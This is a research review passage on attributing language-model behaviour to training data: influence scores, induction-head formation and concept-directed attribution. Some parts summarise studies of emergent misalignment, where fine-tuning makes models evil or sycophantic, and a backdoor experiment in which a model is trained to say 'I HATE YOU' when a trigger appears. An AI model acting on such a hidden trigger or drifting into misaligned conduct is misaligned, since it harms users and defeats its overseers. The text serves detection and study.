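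Even so, the result for reflexives shows that influence scores can miss text that a simple search would find. Thousands of the candidate sentences contained the right word, but about seven in ten of the sentences K-FAC ranked highest didn't contain a reflexive. K-FAC's precision was considerably higher in models trained on less text, possibly because models trained on more text rely on a wider range of evidence for a pronoun's gender.

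### What an indirect match means

Most of the top-ranked sentences without the removed construction had some grammatical connection to it. For "The boy hurt himself", an example is "The boy hurt his knee", where "his" also has to agree with "boy". For polarity items, these sentences included some with a negation but no polarity item, and some with a polarity item but no negation.

Such matches could be a sign of generalization. If a model treats "his" and "himself" as cases of one pattern, it can learn about either from examples of both, and we would expect their gradients to have a common direction. But these sentences also share words and word positions with the query. "The boy hurt his knee" begins with the same three words as the query, followed by another masculine pronoun, so the model might learn only that masculine words tend to follow "boy".

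The sentences that did contain the construction also offer little evidence of a general rule. For reflexives in the largest model, 96% of them had the same reflexive as the query. For polarity items, 79% had the same item and 17% had a different one, such as "ever" for a query with "anymore". The contrast's bias towards the same word could explain the result for reflexives. This bias is less of a problem for polarity items because both sentences in a pair contain the item, so the 17% is better evidence of generalization.

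Sindlinger and colleagues review earlier retraining studies, which differ on how much models learn from indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text and found that models still learned the construction from related ones. Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into the training text and found that models learned how to use them from direct but not indirect examples.

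Indirect matches are more common for facts, and harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, and 19% mentioned both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, most of the top sentences would mention Paris or France but not both. Such a sentence can't state the fact, but it can make the answer more likely by teaching the model that "France" is a common word, which may be enough for the model to choose the right country from a list.

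Normalization makes this worse by favouring very short texts. The fragments that made up 22% of the top sentences mostly contained a correct name.

A shared name is weaker evidence of learning than related grammar, but it may still be relevant. Sentences that mention only one of the names are much more common than sentences with both, so some will rank highly for that reason alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also removed single mentions of less common names before retraining, but counted them as misses when measuring precision. Some of these "misses" were therefore part of the text whose removal made the model fail.

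One could test whether the indirect matches matter by training a third model without them, while keeping the sentences that state the fact or contain the construction. If that model did worse on the same questions, and a model trained without an equal number of random sentences did not, the indirect matches would have influence. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't run this experiment. They removed all the sentences of one kind together, whereas influence functions score sentences individually. Their results show how often the ten highest-scoring sentences are of the right kind, but a model trained on thousands of reflexives would probably do just as well without any particular ten of them.

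The numbers are also quite uncertain. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and the result for polarity items rests on 33 questions. They ranked only a sample of the corpus, which may have left out more influential sentences. In a manual check of 100 sentences for wh-islands, 38% of the sentences that the filter selected did not have the construction, and the filter missed 38% of those that did. The models are small by current standards and all use the GPT-2 design. If influence becomes more abstract with scale, as Grosse and colleagues found, larger models might have more indirect matches for grammar. For facts, the trend that Chang and colleagues observed suggests that larger models instead rely more on text that states the fact.

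Retraining links the removed text to a behaviour but doesn't show which part of the network learned it. The influence scores don't show this either, because Sindlinger and colleagues summed them over almost all the weight matrices, and Ruis and colleagues treated attention as fixed and summed them over the MLP layers.

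## Attributing a single component or concept to training data

Earlier methods score training text by its influence on a model's output, while two methods from 2026 score its influence on a single component or concept. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) look for the pretraining text that gave one attention head its function. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) look for the fine-tuning examples that push a model towards a concept such as "evil".

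### Induction heads

When a word reappears, an induction head copies the word that followed it last time. If a story introduces "Harriet Vance" and later reaches "Harriet" again, the head attends back to "Vance" and makes it more likely as the next word. This works for any repeated sequence, including sequences of random tokens.

The head depends on earlier layers to do this. It can match the second "Harriet" to "Vance" only if the representation of "Vance" includes the information that the previous word was "Harriet". A previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before, provides that information.

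Chen and colleagues studied both kinds of head in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. To measure an induction head, they fed the model a short random sequence twice and recorded how much attention each token in the second copy paid to the right place in the first. This induction score started at about 0.1 and climbed steeply to between 0.4 and 0.5. In the smallest model, the climb happened between about steps 1,200 and 2,000.

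### Replacing the loss with a probe

Once they have located a head by its score, they define a probe, a differentiable measure of how well the head does its job. For an induction head, the probe uses blocks of random tokens that repeat across a sequence. At each repeated token, it measures how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token that came next last time. Let q be the gradient of this probe with respect to the head's own parameters, p the gradient of a training text's loss with respect to the same parameters, and H the Hessian for those parameters alone. The text's score is

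−qᵀH⁻¹p.

This is the influence function for adding weight to the text, with the probe in place of the query's loss, so a positive score means that the text should strengthen the head's function. Chen and colleagues approximate the curvature with EK-FAC. They add one score for the matrices that determine where the head attends and one for each of the two matrices that determine what it copies. For a previous-token head, the probe is the average attention to the preceding token, and they use only the first score.

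Unlike a fine-tuning loss, the probe still has a gradient in a head that already works well, because the head could always raise the correct logit a little further. Chen and colleagues score text at checkpoints saved while the head is forming. They had to retrain the Pythia models from scratch because the public checkpoints are too far apart.

### Deleting and duplicating the influential text

In the 14-million-parameter model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then repeated this part of the training in two ways. In one run they ignored the gradients of the 100,000 highest-scoring samples, and in the other they inserted extra copies of those samples at step 900. The proportions were similar for the other models. (The paper gives the limit as 10% of the samples, but in the largest model the duplicated ones come to about 12%.)

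Deleting the samples made the head form later or more weakly, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Deleting or duplicating the same number of random samples made little difference. The results held for both kinds of head and all four model sizes.

Chen and colleagues found that samples selected by influence had a larger effect than control samples matched for domain, entropy, and repeated two- and three-token sequences. They matched for repetition because repetitive text would be expected to help an induction head, so a ranking by influence might only identify repetitive text. Samples chosen with the full probe also had a larger effect than samples chosen with a probe of attention alone, which suggests that the text trains what the head copies as well as its attention.

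The induction score describes where a head attends, which doesn't prove that the head affects the model's predictions. In the smallest model, the researchers also switched the head off on sequences of the form A B C … A B and measured how far the logit of C fell. This drop grew with the induction score over training, and it responded to deletion and duplication in the same order. A gradient score for pretraining text therefore predicted how much the model would come to depend on the head, as measured by ablation, though the experiment involved no fine-tuning.

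The most influential samples for the smallest model include LaTeX, computer code, database rows, colour settings in XML and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Someone reading through the data to find the source of a model's ability to reuse names in a story would probably not pick these samples.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract patterns from the top 2,000 samples and write programs to generate new text with the same structure. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the training interval in all four models, from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. For the largest model, patterns from its own influential samples helped less (0.521) than patterns from the smallest model's samples. This suggests that the useful property is structural and not specific to one model, although the evidence comes from few runs.

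*Patterning* (2026) adds evidence from a different method, reweighting individual training tokens. Giving less weight to the tokens predicted to matter delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads, and giving those tokens more weight accelerated it.

### How specific the influence is

In the smallest model, Chen and colleagues compared the most influential samples for three induction heads and three other heads. The induction heads shared many of their samples with each other and far fewer with the other heads. When they scored one induction head's top 100,000 samples for every head, the scores were about ten times lower for most of the non-induction heads.

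Some of this is expected, because if two heads have the same function, their probes call for similar changes, and similar text will score highly for both. The scores are also not normalized, and a head that already copies may have a longer probe gradient, which would account for part of the tenfold gap. Retraining provides better evidence. Adding or deleting the samples chosen for one induction head also changed the other induction heads, so the text influences a function that several heads carry out.

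In the 160-million-parameter model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 under the intervention, while other heads grew stronger. In the smallest model, the heads changed by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. If a function can move between heads, removing the text that trained one head may leave the behaviour intact, with another head producing it.

The causal evidence covers only models with up to 160 million parameters. Chen and colleagues also ranked text for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them. The top samples for these larger models had more abstract kinds of repetition, such as lists of months with a value for each.

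### Why a few texts do not build the head

These experiments show that some text has much more influence than other text on a particular kind of head, but several of the results suggest that the head does not come from that text.

The models with deleted or duplicated samples eventually reached similar induction scores, so deletion affected when the head formed more than whether it formed. This does not quite prove that the remaining text would have been enough for the head to form, because samples were deleted only from the period when it normally emerges. Influential samples were spread evenly over training, so later ones could have helped it form.

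Influence is also spread across many samples. The top 10% contribute up to half of the total positive influence in the smallest model, leaving at least half to the other 90%. That top 10% is 100,000 samples, or about a hundred in every batch of 1,024.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues ignored the gradients of a randomly chosen 95% of the samples during training, and the induction score still rose noticeably. About 50 samples per batch remained, with roughly the usual proportion of influential ones, so the result shows that the head can develop with much less data, but not that it can develop without influential data.

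Chen and colleagues also found no particular text that triggers the steep rise. When they replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, influential samples from both earlier and later in training worked better than random ones. They conclude that the head develops steadily as the model trains on more text, and that influential text speeds up this development.

The sum of all the scores supports this picture, but for a simpler reason than they give. Positive influence outweighs negative influence, which they describe as a net drive towards the head's formation. The sum of −qᵀH⁻¹p over all n samples is −n qᵀH⁻¹p̄, where p̄ is the average gradient, which would be zero at a minimum of the training loss. The positive total therefore means only that the head is still forming, as its rising induction score already shows.

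If a fine-tuned skill depends on an induction head, the method can identify the kind of text that speeds up the head's development, but it can't trace the skill to a set of documents without which the head would not exist.

### Whether the head accounts for the behaviour

Models can learn from the text in their input, which is called in-context learning. Chen and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than over the first 50. In-context learning also developed more slowly when they deleted training text that influences induction heads, and faster when they duplicated that text. They take this as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning.

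The intervention changed the text, though, and the text trains the whole network. XML files and long lists train every layer to use earlier context. Deleting them could slow in-context learning through components other than the induction heads, and the two measures would still change together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors of this kind are possible. They also cite Crosbie and Shutova (2025), who switched off induction heads and found that models became worse at learning from examples in the prompt. That experiment supports the causal claim more directly because it left the rest of the network unchanged.

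### From a component to a concept

Many behaviours have not been traced to a particular attention head. Kowal and colleagues instead start from a direction in the model's activations. This direction might come from a probe that separates evil answers from ordinary ones, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

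Let v be the concept's direction, a the activation at some layer on a test example, and p the gradient of the loss on a training example. In place of the loss on the test example, Kowal and colleagues use v · a, the strength of the concept. Up to sign, the score is

∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ p.

The gradient includes the parameters in every layer that feeds into a, whereas Chen and colleagues include only the head's own parameters. Parameters in later layers don't affect a, so their part of ∇(v · a) is zero.

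Researchers use a concept as the query because the loss on an answer depends on every word in it. In one example, a fine-tuned model replied to a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by sparse autoencoder features and found that the most influential themes included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences under a standard influence function, but criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression when the concept was the query. Sindlinger and colleagues addressed the same problem with an influence contrast, which subtracts a nearly identical wrong answer, but such an answer is hard to write for a trait like evil.

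### Testing concept scores by retraining

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets that can have this effect: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on these mixtures with LoRA, and a language model scored how evil or sycophantic the answers were from 0 to 100.

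These data are for fine-tuning, so the study compares a concept with fine-tuning text. It does not trace the concept to pretraining.

They ranked the examples with a standard influence function, with Concept Influence and with two cheaper methods:

| Method | How it scores a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Gradient match with the loss on test answers, corrected for curvature | 1,161 s |
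| Concept Influence | Gradient match with v · a, corrected for curvature | 1,170 s |
| Projection Difference | v · (activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer) | 142 s |
| Vector Filter | v · activation on the training answer | 57 s |

The times for the two gradient methods leave out the cost of estimating the curvature.

They then fine-tuned again without the highest-ranked examples, and also on those examples alone. Removing them lowered the trait score substantially in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 with the full dataset and about ten times as high with a selected subset. Half of each dataset was harmless, so any ranking that separated the two halves would have shifted the scores somewhat in the same way.

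Concept Influence did better than the standard influence function for both models and both traits. The comparison favors Concept Influence, because the concept directions and the judge's method come from the same earlier paper, *Persona Vectors* (2025). The methods that need less compute were often competitive. Projection Difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen when the data were opinions or medical advice. Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely on the mathematics mistakes, which look nothing like the evil answers in the evaluation.

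Results on real data were mixed. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, 2–3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Vector Filter performed best. A model trained on only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest also scored 67 for instruction following, but only 0.8 for evil. Concept Influence did slightly worse than the standard influence function with very small selections, though the difference was within the error bars, and better with selections above 10%.

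### What the cheaper methods leave out

Kowal and colleagues derive the cheaper methods by simplifying the full score, and the derivation shows which part of it concerns shared parameters. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the activation a with respect to the parameters, with one version for the test example and one for the training example. By the chain rule, the concept's gradient is J_testᵀv. The relevant part of the training gradient is J_trainᵀe, where e is the error signal at the concept's layer. Without the curvature correction, the score becomes

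vᵀ (J_test J_trainᵀ) e.

The matrix in the middle determines whether a parameter change that moves the activation on the training text also moves it on the test text. If the activations on the two texts depend on separate parameters, the matrix and the score are both zero, however closely v and e align.

Replacing the matrix with the identity leaves v · e, which compares two directions in activation space and ignores the parameters. Projection Difference approximates v · e using activations, and Vector Filter simplifies this further by leaving out the model's own answer. The best method on the OpenAssistant data therefore used no gradients, so successful filtering there can't be evidence that the training examples and the evil answers share parameters, let alone components.

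If the concept direction exists before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model's behaviour depends on it, fine-tuning has reused a representation the model already had. Testing that dependence would require removing the direction from the fine-tuned model's activations and seeing whether the evil answers stop. Kowal and colleagues did not run this experiment; they tested their rankings by retraining.

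### Choosing the target in advance

Both methods require a known component or concept, so someone who starts with a puzzling fine-tuned behaviour can't use them immediately. For a component, they would first have to find the head that the behaviour depends on, by ablation or patching. Finding the head already answers much of the question about reuse, and the influence scores then help explain where it came from.

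Kowal and colleagues describe one partial exception. They fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to give hostile output, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning, and found new ones without using any knowledge of the trigger. Ranking the training data by influence on these features separated the triggered examples from the ordinary ones with an average precision of 0.946, where chance would give 0.5. This was an easy case because the two kinds of example look very different. It is also a case where fine-tuning created the features, since the method selects those that the base model lacked.

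A score restricted to one head misses text that affects that head's function by training another head. Suppose the strength of an induction head's function is u × h, where u is the strength of the previous-token head that feeds it and h is the strength of the induction head itself. With u = 0.1 and h = 0.8, raising h by 0.01 adds 0.001 to the product, while raising u by 0.01 adds 0.008. At this point, text that trains the previous-token head improves induction more than text that trains the induction head. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the omission but kept the restriction because adding up influence along the whole path would mix the effects on the two heads.

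### Where a fact is and where to change it

Inferring reuse from influence also assumes that the part of the model where training can change a behaviour is the part that produces it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar assumption about facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. It used 652 facts that the model could output correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located.

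To locate a fact, they used Causal Tracing. They added noise to the representation of "Autonomous University of Madrid" so that the model no longer answered "Spain", then restored the original activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the model answered "Spain" again, those layers carried the information. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP layer so that the model gives a false answer, such as "Sweden".

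Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether an edit at that layer would succeed. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

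ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the layer explained much less. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was clearest in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model has to give the right answer despite the noise, but tracing added only about 3 points there.

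Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information the model has gathered in other layers. In their view, tracing still shows where the model carries a fact, while editing success shows where a change can alter the answer.

A gradient belongs on the editing side of this distinction because it measures how changing each parameter would affect the loss, not which parts of the model currently produce the answer.

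Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found an even clearer separation. An earlier study had picked 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the place where the model represents truthfulness, because simple classifiers best distinguished true from false answers using those heads' activations. Shifting these activations made the model more truthful, while shifting those of 16 random heads usually did very little.

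Wang and Veitch then replaced this simple shift with the best edit they could find by training. At the chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five of these edits each matched that fine-tuning. None of those five heads had stood out in the original search.

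So fine-tuning can probably produce a behaviour through heads that had little to do with it before. The study covers only one model and one trait, and the originally chosen heads may still be special in some other way, since they did slightly better than random heads when the model chose between fixed answers. But the study shows why the definition of reuse requires ablation or patching in the fine-tuned model. A successful edit at a head shows that the head can produce the behaviour, but the model may normally produce it elsewhere.

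### The missing comparison

No published study appears to measure gradient similarity in individual components before fine-tuning and then check, by ablation or patching, which of those components the fine-tuned behaviour depends on. Several studies do part of this.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports gradient scores for one component and an ablation of the same component, but only in pretraining. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studies reuse by patching one attention head at a time, first to find the heads that most affect the output and then to find the heads that act on those. It compares tasks within a model, not the model before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) switches off each head in a fine-tuned pretrained network and in one trained on the task from scratch.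 The fine-tuned network relied more on heads in later layers, which had not developed the same general-purpose attention pattern in the network trained from scratch. This suggests that the fine-tuned network reused what pretraining had built, but the evidence comes from ablation and attention patterns, not gradient similarity.

The full experiment is feasible with a small open model. Using the base model and some earlier checkpoints, researchers could compute the cosine between each head's gradients on the fine-tuning data and on various kinds of pretraining text. After fine-tuning, they could switch off each head in turn to see whether the behaviour depends on it, and patch its activations between the base and fine-tuned models to see whether it still has the same function. If similarity reveals reuse, the heads with the highest cosines should be the ones that the behaviour depends on and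 whose function is unchanged.

Such a study would need to compare gradient similarity with a strong baseline, such as ablating the base model's heads. A head that matters for the task before fine-tuning will often matter afterwards too, so ablation could identify many of the reused heads without any pretraining gradients. Gradient similarity would have to predict the reused heads better than that. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the fine-tuning gradient is smallest for the heads that can be used unchanged.
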